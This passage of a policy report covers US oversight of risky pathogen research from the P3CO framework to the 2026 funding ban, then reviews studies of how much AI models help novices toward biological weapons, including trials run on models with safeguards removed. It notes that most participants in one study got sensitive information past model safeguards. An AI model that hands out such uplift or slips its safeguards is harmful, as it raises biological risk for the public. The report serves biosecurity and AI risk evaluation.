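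Other evidence suggests that funders failed to refer some projects. Epstein cites a survey by David Gillum and colleagues that asked biosafety professionals whether their institutions did research that "may generate" ePPPs. Of the 361 who answered, 63 said yes. Some of those 63 may have worked at the same institution, and "may generate" is a looser test than "reasonably anticipated". Epstein concluded that either biosafety professionals misunderstood the definition or most ePPP research was escaping review, and he found neither possibility reassuring.

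An independent audit of grants that NIAID did not refer could help to settle this. If auditors read a random sample of 300 and found none that needed review, they could be 95 per cent confident that the share of unreferred grants needing review was below 1 per cent. The review group could not check this itself, because it saw only what funders sent. Its record suggests that a missed referral would matter, since it asked for changes to two of the four projects and, by ASPR's account, rejected the ePPP parts of the other two.

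### What "reasonably anticipated" could mean

The framework never defined "reasonably anticipated," the phrase on which every referral depended. It directed readers to the NSABB's 2016 report for examples, but GAO found that those examples only repeated the definition. One expert told GAO that some people would take the phrase to mean that a project was more likely than not to produce an ePPP, and others that it was certain to.

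Both readings set the bar very high for a danger of this size. Suppose ten projects each have a 10 per cent chance of producing a virus that could cause a pandemic. None of them is more likely than not to do so, and none would go to the review group. Yet the chance that at least one of the ten produces such a virus is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or 65 per cent.

Officials at HHS and the CDC told GAO that the wording was open to interpretation and that more clarity would help. NIH officials called the criteria well defined, although NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases. That instruction was sensible, but it applied only to one institute, and HHS had no equivalent for its other funders.

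Some virologists think clearer wording would not be enough. Lowen, Casadevall and colleagues (2023), in *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined*, argue that nobody can reasonably anticipate these outcomes, because scientists do not fully understand what makes even the best-studied pathogens spread or cause disease. Epstein replies that any policy meant to prevent a dangerous result must rely on a forecast, since the alternative is to do the experiment and then decide whether it should have gone ahead.

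Lowen and colleagues are right that the forecasts will be poor, but reviewers can use a poor forecast if they know what probability should trigger a referral. The May 2024 policy moved in this direction by defining the phrase as a "non-trivial likelihood" as judged by relevant experts. This definition rules out both of the readings that GAO heard, though it still doesn't give a number.

NIH also had to decide whether the forecast applied to the virus at the start of an experiment or the one at the end. It funded an EcoHealth Alliance project on bat coronaviruses, part of which took place at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH told GAO that the project fell outside the framework because the bat viruses had not been shown to infect people, and because it did not expect the experiments to make them more harmful or transmissible in humans. The first reason is weak because, as Epstein explains,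 the definition applied to the virus at the end of an experiment, which did not have to start as a human pathogen.

The second reason was a forecast, and NIH guarded against being wrong by requiring the researchers to stop work and report back if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. This limit was clearer than "reasonably anticipated", but NIH relied on the researchers to report when they had crossed it. NIH has said that the viruses in this project were too genetically different from the virus that causes COVID-19 to have given rise to it.

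### The Boston University hybrid

In October 2022, a study at Boston University exposed another gap in the definition. Gillum and Vogel (2022) explained that the researchers wanted to know why the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus was relatively mild, so they tested a hybrid of omicron and an older strain in mice. Live Science's *Lab-made COVID-19 hybrid sparks controversy* reports that the hybrid killed 80 per cent of the infected mice, while omicron killed none and the original strain killed all.

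The hybrid was therefore much deadlier than one of its parents and somewhat less deadly than the other. News reports accused the team of making the virus more lethal. Boston University's *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request* said the researchers had made a less dangerous version. Each side compared the hybrid with a different parent, and the framework did not settle which comparison was correct, because it defined an ePPP as the product of enhancing "a pathogen" without explaining what to compare a hybrid with.

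Experts who knew the rules also read them differently. Syra Madad, who co-chaired the NSABB's review of the framework, told Zimmer and Mueller (2022) of The New York Times that the Boston study "certainly looks like it meets the criteria" for referral. But CBS News reported that FDA committees had decided a similar study, which also tested hybrids of omicron and an older strain in mice, was not P3CO research. Some scientists thought the Boston study would have passed a review anyway. Jesse Bloom, a virologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center, pointed out that the coronavirus was already rampant among people.

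Before the experiment, it was unclear whether the hybrid would be as mild as omicron or nearly as deadly as the older strain. A funder that referred only near-certain cases might not have sent the work for review, while one that followed NIAID's advice to err on the side of inclusion probably would have. Emily Erbelding, a NIAID division director, said her agency would have wanted to discuss the plans in advance and could then have prepared a referral, according to The Hill's *NIH looking into Boston University’s COVID-19 research*.

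It was unclear whether NIAID had any right to that discussion. The researchers' paper listed five NIH grants, and on 20 October NIH (2022) wrote to the university about them. Waters (2022), the university's associate provost for research, replied that the researchers should not have cited three of the grants and that the other two were for equipment. The university said it had paid for the study itself. If so, the framework did not apply, however dangerous the virus might have been.

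Scientific American's *Which COVID Studies Pose a Biohazard?* reported that a university biosafety committee and a Boston public health board had approved the work. But whether the government reviewed it depended on which budget the researchers had charged.

The government's list of dangerous agents, which applies to laboratories regardless of who funds them, did not cover the Boston hybrid either. In November 2021 the CDC added hybrids of the COVID-19 virus and the 2003 SARS virus to the list, after an institution volunteered that it was planning such work, but the Boston hybrid combined two strains of the COVID-19 virus.

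### Reviewers without names

HHS did not publish who sat on the review group or how it applied the eight criteria. Researchers and the public sometimes learned of its decisions late. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* reports that HHS approved new ePPP experiments without public notice, and that the news came out in January 2019. Officials told GAO that secrecy protected applicants' ideas and allowed frank discussion. It also protected staff, some of whom had received threats because people associated them with gain-of-function research.

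The threats are a good reason to withhold the reviewers' names, but they don't explain why HHS could not publish the reviewers' qualifications or describe how they weighed a proposal, as NIH does for its ordinary grant reviews. GAO tests oversight bodies for ability to carry out reviews, transparency, expertise, independence and power to enforce. It found shortcomings in the first two and could not fully assess expertise because of the secrecy.

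GAO recommended that HHS define "reasonably anticipated" and publish more about the review process. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and GAO still listed both recommendations as open in March 2025, more than two years later.

### A wider definition and the virologists' objections

Nine days after GAO published its report, the NSABB voted unanimously for an overhaul at its January meeting (NSABB (2023)). COVID-19 had shown that a virus that kills only a small share of the people it infects can still cause a catastrophe, and such a virus might not count as "highly virulent". The board proposed to include pathogens that were moderately transmissible or virulent, provided they were also likely to pose a severe threat to public health or national security.

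The draft that NSABB members considered in January joined the two traits with "and/or", so one of them might have been enough. Epstein describes the final version, published in March, as requiring both. The board also wanted to end the automatic exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work, with a fast review for urgent cases, and it wanted researchers and their institutions to identify risky projects first. But it kept the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which the draft definition used twice.

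Lowen and colleagues warned that the January draft would make reviewers examine so many harmless projects that useful research would slow down. They noted that "virulence" is always relative to some other strain. This was the problem in the Boston case. Under a broad definition, they argued, even the routine upkeep of laboratory strains might need federal approval, and institutions with little money might give up microbiology. They doubted that scientists could have tracked the coronavirus and developed vaccines so quickly in 2020 under the proposed rules.

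Two of the authors, Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale, had biosecurity experience, having served on the NSABB during the H5N1 dispute. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported that 150 virologists had issued a similar warning. At the January meeting, board member Mark Denison said that the new scope might be too broad and that the draft offered no quick way to release harmless work from review. At the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the director, Thomas Inglesby, welcomed the proposals, but his colleague Gigi Gronvall thought they would slow or stop necessary research.

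The old framework offers little evidence for or against these predictions, because four reviews in seven years could not have slowed microbiology much. The virologists' case is strongest for surveillance, where a delay of weeks could make a result useless, and weaker for experiments that can wait. As the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) argued, members of the public would bear the risk of a pandemic without having agreed to it, and most would never have heard of the research.

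Both sides wanted clearer rules, but such rules are hard to write. A list of named pathogens is easy to check but misses cases such as the Boston hybrid. A definition based on what a pathogen can do covers new cases, but applying it requires predicting those abilities. Lowen and colleagues suggested testing the guidance at a few institutions before requiring it everywhere. Such a trial could give several committees the same proposals, and if they disagreed about which to refer, the government would know that the wording needed revision.

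### Research the government does not fund

The board and its critics agreed that oversight should cover research regardless of who funds it. The NSABB had recommended this in 2016, and Nir Eyal, a bioethicist at Rutgers University, reminded the January meeting that the government had never acted on it. White House officials told GAO that they had focused on federal grants because they understood that these funded most ePPP research, but they could not say how much was privately funded.

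The biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz proposed replacing the framework with a national policy for all relevant research, run by a new agency for managing biological risks. This would extend oversight to privately funded research, and it could also stop institutes from deciding whether projects they wanted to fund needed review by anyone else. Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025) later described their own version of an independent body in *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority*. Gerald Parker, a co-author, had chaired the NSABB during its 2023 review.

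The government can set conditions on the research it funds, but it needs a law to regulate privately funded work. Congress could have passed one in December 2022, when it told the White House to write a new policy on enhanced pathogens, but it limited that instruction to federally funded research. Epstein suggests that HHS might instead use the existing law on dangerous agents and add ePPPs to the list, defining them by what they can do.

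He warns that this could fail in court. The Constitution requires a law to be clear enough for people to know what it forbids, and judges might find a definition based on expected transmissibility and virulence too subjective. HHS could use "reasonably anticipated" in its funding rules for years without defining it, but a private laboratory facing penalties could challenge the phrase.

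## From case review to a ban on categories of research

Between 2024 and 2026 the government wrote two replacements for the P3CO framework. The first kept case-by-case review and extended it to more research. The second barred federal money for whole categories of experiment, even if a researcher could show that the benefits justified the risks.

### The 2024 policy that never took effect

In May 2024 the White House merged the P3CO and DURC rules. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributed the change to the COVID-19 pandemic and to concern about US-funded experiments on bat viruses in Wuhan. The new policy would require special review for more studies, though it was narrower than a 2023 proposal. Funding agencies still decided which projects qualified.

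Marc Lipsitch, who had campaigned for tighter rules for a decade, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways" than the old guidance, but he regretted that the government would not give the public detailed information about risky work.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to NIH's *Implementation Update* (7 May 2025). President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May, so the government never learned whether clearer wording would have fixed the weaknesses of the P3CO framework.

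### Which projects NIH suspended

The order directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defined by seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to drugs. Within two days, NIH stopped accepting applications for such research. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) of 18 June ended support for these projects in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended all the others until a new policy was in place. NIH refused to consider exceptions. It had granted them to nearly half the projects halted in 2014.

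In July NIH suspended about 40 projects. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis (TB) and HIV, counted at least 22 on TB and reported that NIH had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* article, TB kills more than a million people a year, but scientists don't usually expect it to cause a dangerous outbreak because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. The article also reports that some of the other halted projects studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly.

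NIH flagged 12 of the TB awards under the outcome that concerns drug resistance. Treatment Action Group objected that most of the suspended TB studies were looking for genes that already help the bacterium survive drugs or the immune system, and that some were trying to weaken the bacterium.

In a social media post reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH explained how it chose the projects. The director's office asked NIAID for every project that could meet the definition. NIAID staff drew up a list, then removed projects they judged not to meet the definition. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list. Treatment Action Group, citing the Washington Post, says he added nearly a dozen TB studies that NIH reviewers had considered safe.

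Memoli's order would have been reasonable if the suspension had been short, since a final decision on each project was to follow. But the suspension lasted more than a year, and NIH had set aside the only expert judgement it had about which projects were dangerous.

The list also seems to have missed the research that prompted the order. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, reported that the list included almost no virology. Richard Ebright, the Rutgers biologist who had opposed the H5N1 experiments, said dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the definition, and he accused virology staff of failing to report them. If he is right, Memoli's order could not have fixed the omission, because it restored only projects that staff had identified.

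### Seven prohibited outcomes

The U.S. Government dated its new policy 20 July 2026 and released it eight days later. It bars federal funding for research that seeks or achieves any of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
2. weakening beneficial immune responses to the agent, or vaccines against it;
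3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or preventive treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include trade losses in an important farm commodity and a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. They can also include an information hazard, meaning harm from what the research reveals. An agency can therefore refuse to fund an experiment because its results would be dangerous to know. The NSABB had to consider that danger after the H5N1 papers were already written.

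Mirror organisms are microbes engineered from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life. In theory they could threaten all living things, though 虎嗅网 notes that some scientists think a ban is premature.

The 2012 DURC policy named almost the same seven effects as the 2026 policy, but they led only to a review and a plan for reducing the risk. The 2026 policy made them grounds for refusing funding and dropped the list of 15 agents. The rules now apply to laboratories working with unlisted agents, but the list had also kept most low-risk research outside them.

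### Between the ban and the review board

A project's treatment depends on how likely a listed outcome is, assuming that the consequences could be serious.

| Likelihood of a listed outcome | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| The project seeks or achieves it, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so | Barred |
| Relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood" | Allowed only if an independent review finds that the project falls outside the ban |
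| Technically possible but highly unlikely | Allowed without that review |

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) called the difference between the banned and the reviewable research ambiguous. A project with a 10 per cent chance of producing a pandemic virus certainly needs a review, because 10 per cent is not trivial. But the policy does not specify whether 10 per cent is also "substantial". If it is, the project is banned and the board cannot approve it.

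The board's task also differs from the P3CO reviewers', who asked whether a project's benefits justified its risks. A researcher whose work might produce a listed outcome must now submit a plan for changing the experiment to avoid that outcome, and the board checks whether the plan is good enough. But a footnote requires agencies to weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against the possible harm. If a large enough benefit can take a project outside the definition, the ban still involves case-by-case judgement.

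The policy gave the funding agencies 90 days to create a single government-wide board. Its members must come from fields such as microbiology, ethics, law enforcement and cybersecurity, and it must publish their names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The board should finish an ordinary review within 90 days and an urgent one within 30, and it must report on its recommendations every year. It may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their projects fall outside the policy. The P3CO reviewers had no such power, so these audits may be the most useful change if the board has enough staff to do them.

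The funding agencies set up the board and still make the final decision after receiving its recommendation, but they cannot fund a borderline project without a review. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, was therefore only partly right when he wrote in The Wall Street Journal, according to 虎嗅网, that funders would no longer evaluate their own work.

### Duties and penalties

Every researcher who applies for federal life-science funding must state in writing whether the project is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research. If it might, the researcher and a committee at their institution must analyse the risks and benefits before applying. An official at the institution then certifies that the application is truthful.

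These duties continue after the award. A researcher who finds that the work may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and tell the institution and the funder within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that violates the rules can lose current federal funding and be ineligible for new life-science funding for up to five years. These penalties can apply even for failing to recognise an outcome that nobody anticipated.

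They also give institutions a strong reason to be cautious. Suppose a university has 200 federally funded projects, a review delays one of them by six months, and a violation costs the university all its funding for five years. The university would lose six project-months to the review and 12,000 to the penalty. Counting only time, it should ask for a review whenever it sees more than a 0.05 per cent chance of a violation. Agencies might never impose such a harsh penalty, but university lawyers have to consider it. If many universities reason this way, they will swamp the board with harmless projects, or researchers will avoid the subject.

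### Medicines, private laboratories and AI

The policy states that it does not prohibit developing "essential medical products" or countermeasures against biological weapons. HHS says this protects work on vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. But the policy does not define "essential", and it protects development, which comes late in the process. A study of how TB becomes resistant to a drug may lead to a better drug ten years later. The 2025 suspensions suggest that officials could treat such a study as dangerous and not count it as developing a medical product.

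The ban does not cover private research. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping such research would need a new law, and it asks a group of agencies to explore the options. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must check all their research, however they pay for it, and report any dangerous gain-of-function work to their main federal funder once a year. Boston University would have had to check its hybrid coronavirus under this rule, even though it said it had paid for the study itself. The government only encourages companies with no federal money to set up similar oversight, but warns that declining may affect their chances of federal funding later.

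The clause on AI distinguishes designing an organism from making one. If someone uses a computer model to design a pathogen and then proposes to create it, the policy applies as it would to any other experiment. Researchers may continue purely computational work, even if they design "novel forms of biological agents", unless the work involves a foreign entity of concern. The White House science office must convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology, but the policy gives the group no deadline and no power to restrict anything.

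This distinction is defensible because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. However, the policy also recognises that information, which includes a design for a dangerous pathogen, can be harmful in itself. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that technology executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had signed an open letter a month earlier calling for mandatory screening of DNA orders. They warned that AI might erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons. Screening would catch some attempts to turn a design into an organism, but NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that the federal rules cover only federally funded science.

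### The November deadline

Agencies had 120 days from the policy's date, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions. An earlier passage in the policy instead gives them 180 days, which would extend the deadline to mid-January 2027. It is unclear whether any agency met the November deadline or whether the review board exists. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, a web page that NIH updated before that deadline, listed no guidance for carrying out the ban.

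The delay matters most to the scientists whose projects NIH suspended in 2025. NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the suspension would end only when both the guidance and the review board were in place. Projects halted in July 2025 had been suspended for about 16 months by the November deadline.

NIH published a separate draft policy on laboratory safety in August. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the policy would extend the existing safety guidelines to all biological hazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. It could affect how safely laboratories work, but it does not determine which experiments the ban covers.

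### Supporters and critics

When Trump signed the order, Bhattacharya told reporters that gain-of-function research "does not protect us from pandemics" and might cause one by accident. In *Announcement* (Bhattacharya, 2026), he called the final policy the first explicit prohibition on such work. Ebright had praised the order as a "major step" and argued that a ban should cover American laboratories as well as foreign ones, because the research was just as dangerous in either place. Senator Rand Paul sought more independent oversight and had repeatedly introduced bills to create a separate agency that would review risky projects for every federal funder, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

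The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) supports oversight of pathogen research but warned that broad definitions and heavy penalties would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. ASM's members have funding at stake, but the suspensions of tuberculosis research support its complaint that the definitions are too broad.

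Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said she thought the policy aimed to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). She also argued that scientists often can't predict an experiment's result, which is why they do the experiment. Lipsitch's criticism carries particular weight because he wanted stricter controls. He said the policy could be anything "from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how agencies applied it.

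The P3CO record suggests that most of the research the ban stops will be work that a narrower ban would allow. Reviewers allowed only two projects involving enhanced pandemic pathogens to go ahead in seven years. If funders referred everything they should have, a ban limited to such pathogens would have stopped only those two. NIH suspended about 20 times as many projects in a single month under the wider definition.

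### Why the government changed the standard

New evidence about laboratory risk does not explain the change. The 2014 pause was meant to allow time for a risk study, but NIH tied the end of the 2025 suspension to a new policy and its administration. The policy states that in some "clear cases" the benefits do not outweigh the risks, but it cites no new estimate of how often accidents happen or how much the research helps.

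The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 had more influence. Britschgi writes that Bhattacharya and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had both said gain-of-function research in Wuhan created the virus. Other scientists think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals. Politicians were still arguing about the origin when the government released the policy, and Anthony Fauci faced a contentious Senate hearing the next day.

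Someone can reasonably worry more about laboratories without knowing where COVID-19 came from. Suppose research causes a pandemic somewhere in the world either once in 100 years or once in 10,000 years, on average. Proof that it had caused one in the past ten years would multiply the odds in favour of the higher rate by about 96. Proof that COVID-19 came from animals, with no other research-related pandemic in those ten years, would multiply them by only about 0.9, because ten years without a research-related pandemic are likely at either rate. A natural origin would therefore be only weak evidence that the research is safe. Nor would a laboratory origin necessarily justify this ban, since a laboratory can also release a natural virus that it has collected and never altered.

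The change came mostly from a new judgement about who bears the burden of proof. Under the P3CO framework, when nobody knew whether an experiment would produce a dangerous virus, the funder could decide that it did not expect one and let the work proceed. Whenever the danger is more than trivial, the 2026 policy requires the researcher to show that the experiment falls outside the ban.

Bhattacharya's view of the benefits makes this easier to defend. If the research does nothing to prevent pandemics, little is lost by stopping it, and even a small chance of disaster justifies a ban. But Gryphon's study had found some of the research critical, and had used work on the 1918 flu virus as a benchmark for tolerable risk. Ten years later the government put recreating extinct viruses on its list of prohibited outcomes, although nobody had measured the risk again.

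## What the evidence on AI and biological weapons shows, and what is disputed

Researchers have repeatedly studied the biological risks of AI since 2023, but they still disagree about how much the models would help someone make and release a biological weapon. Testing this directly would be unethical, so every study tests a safer and usually much easier task.

### Four kinds of evidence

The cheapest tests compare a model's score on written questions with that of experts. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers problems that arise in laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model answered 43.8 per cent of the questions correctly, while virologists scored 22.1 per cent on questions in their own fields. The score shows what the model knows, but it doesn't show whether people could understand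 its answers or act on them.

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length and judge how much its answers would help an attacker. They can follow up on weak answers and notice subtle errors, but the result depends on their opinion, and there is often no comparison group.

In a planning trial, some participants use a model and the internet, others use the internet alone, and graders score the plans they write. This measures the model's uplift only for written plans. Laboratory trials come closest to the actual making of a biological weapon because participants do physical work, but they use harmless materials in a laboratory that someone else has equipped.

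*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) stresses how many steps in an attack the studies leave out. An attacker needs the intention and an idea, and then has to produce, test and release a biological agent. A model that makes information easier to find adds little risk if the attacker would fail at a later step anyway.

### Planning trials on paper

Concern began with a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023. Within an hour, students with no scientific training had got chatbots to name possible pandemic pathogens and suggest ways to obtain them. The organisers concluded that AI would make such pathogens widely accessible, but no group had tried the same exercise using only the internet, a comparison that later trials added.

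| Trial | Participants | Internet-only group? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, 2023 | 9–12 students | No | Potential for uplift |
| RAND, 2024 | 45 people with varied expertise | Yes | No significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates | Yes | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Not stated | Yes | "Minor uplift", significance unclear |

Peppin and colleagues concluded from these results that the evidence did not support the popular fears. That conclusion was reasonable in December 2024, although the trials were small and the models were much weaker than today's. Several of the sceptics worked for Cohere or Mistral, which develop AI models, so they had a stake in the question too.

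Gryphon Scientific, the firm that modelled the risks of gain-of-function research for NIH, took part in all three trials that had a comparison group. The consulting company Deloitte bought Gryphon in April 2024 and graded Anthropic's next trial. The debates over gain-of-function research and over AI and biological weapons therefore depend on some of the same few specialists.

In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use Anthropic's model Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic combined the trial with red-teaming and question sets. It reported in the *System card* for Claude Opus 4 that it could not rule out a dangerous level of uplift, and released the model with stricter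 safeguards.

RAND and OpenAI in effect applied a rule-in standard, while Anthropic applied a rule-out standard. The models also differed, but the difference in standards alone could have produced these opposite conclusions.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Before 2026, the few published studies of hands-on laboratory work had at most ten participants or were brief. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Two funders each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the study's design.

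The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so they were more like stolen copies than public chatbots.

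Participants came to the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but nobody taught them biology. Their five tasks together represented the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. To prevent anyone from making something dangerous, the researchers used only harmless materials and kept the tasks separate. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

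The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 |

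The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

The result for growing cells was more suggestive. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear about 6 per cent of the time, just above the conventional 5 per cent limit for significance. Among people who attended regularly the figure was 2.5 per cent, but excluding the others weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives. The researchers also tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect and the four tests were independent, at least one would reach the 6 per cent level in AI's favour about one time in five.

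AI users did succeed at growing cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, they found that a larger share of the AI group than of the control group had completed each of 21 steps. They also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability of some benefit. This is the trial's most informative estimate, but it deserves less trust than the main result because the researchers decided on the analysis only after seeing how few people finished.

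Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models had helped them, while those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. On the DNA task, AI users requested materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often gave wrong answers. People who used AI more heavily did not do significantly better at growing cells.

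### What "no significant difference" leaves open

A significance test measures how surprising the results would be if AI had no effect. Unsurprising results can mean that AI has no effect, or that too few people succeeded for the test to detect one.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, or about 14 successes against 31. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. The actual totals were five successes in the internet group and four in the AI group. Given the internet group's five, the AI group would have needed at least 13 to pass the test, more than two and a half times the other group's rate. The researchers calculated that the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting one that tripled them.

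A trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. If success were ten times rarer, and AI raised it from 0.66 to 1.32 per cent, the trial would need about 2,800 people in each group. Trials that come closer to the full difficulty of making a weapon must therefore be larger, because fewer people succeed. This is a good reason to measure intermediate steps, even though progress on them may not lead to success.

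A small advantage on each task might also compound. If AI made success on each of five independent tasks 1.42 times as likely, it would make success on all five nearly six times as likely. The trial showed no sign of this, however. In the same statistical model, AI made success on the three central tasks together only an estimated 1.32 times as likely.

An official applying a rule-in standard would find no proof of uplift here. Under a rule-out standard, the most important figure is the interval's upper bound of 2.6, which does not exclude a model that more than doubles a novice's chances. Hong and colleagues present the same bound as reassuring because it makes much larger effects unlikely. Both readings are correct. There is no agreement on how much added risk is tolerable, which also kept Gryphon's study from settling the virus dispute.

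### Larger gains on a screen

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported a much larger effect. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

This doesn't contradict the laboratory trial. An accurate answer is enough to complete a task on a screen, but in a laboratory a person still has to act on it. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI uplift exists mainly for digital work, and they warn against directly comparing estimates from such different tests.

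The models alone often outperformed the novices using them. Some novices must therefore have ignored good answers or failed to ask for them, so Zhang's figure may understate what a more skilled user would gain. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

### What Anthropic concluded in 2026

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which it defines in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, its published report on the model's tests. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

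Anthropic has placed each of its strongest models since June above CB-1 and below CB-2, but it has not always been confident. In February, before it used these names, it wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that confidently ruling out its higher threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult", partly because the model did so well on the tests meant to show that it fell below that threshold. In June, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 that the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

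Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reported only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 across the company's biological and chemical tests. Opus 5.5 still had several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and these limited its ability to stand in for scarce experts.

Anthropic tested how much Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, could help specialists, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants worked for up to 16 hours on one of two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements. Both were apparently harmless stand-ins for weapons work. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports. The equivalent estimate for reports made with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Of 32 participants, 27 said they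 could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited only loosely relevant research and overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

Graders estimated the time saved without a comparison group, so their estimate is weaker evidence of uplift than a randomised trial would give. The low feasibility scores support Anthropic's conclusion better, because an attacker gains little from producing an unworkable plan faster. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews each new system card, agreed with the decision but complained that outsiders could not tell what score would have changed it. He also doubted that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

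Anthropic's CB-1 finding does not necessarily contradict the laboratory trial, which did not establish that AI helped at all. CB-1 concerns people with some technical background, while the trial tested novices, and the models are more than a year apart. Anthropic also treats a model as having the capability when the company cannot confidently rule it out, as it did with Opus 4.

### Models that outpace the trials

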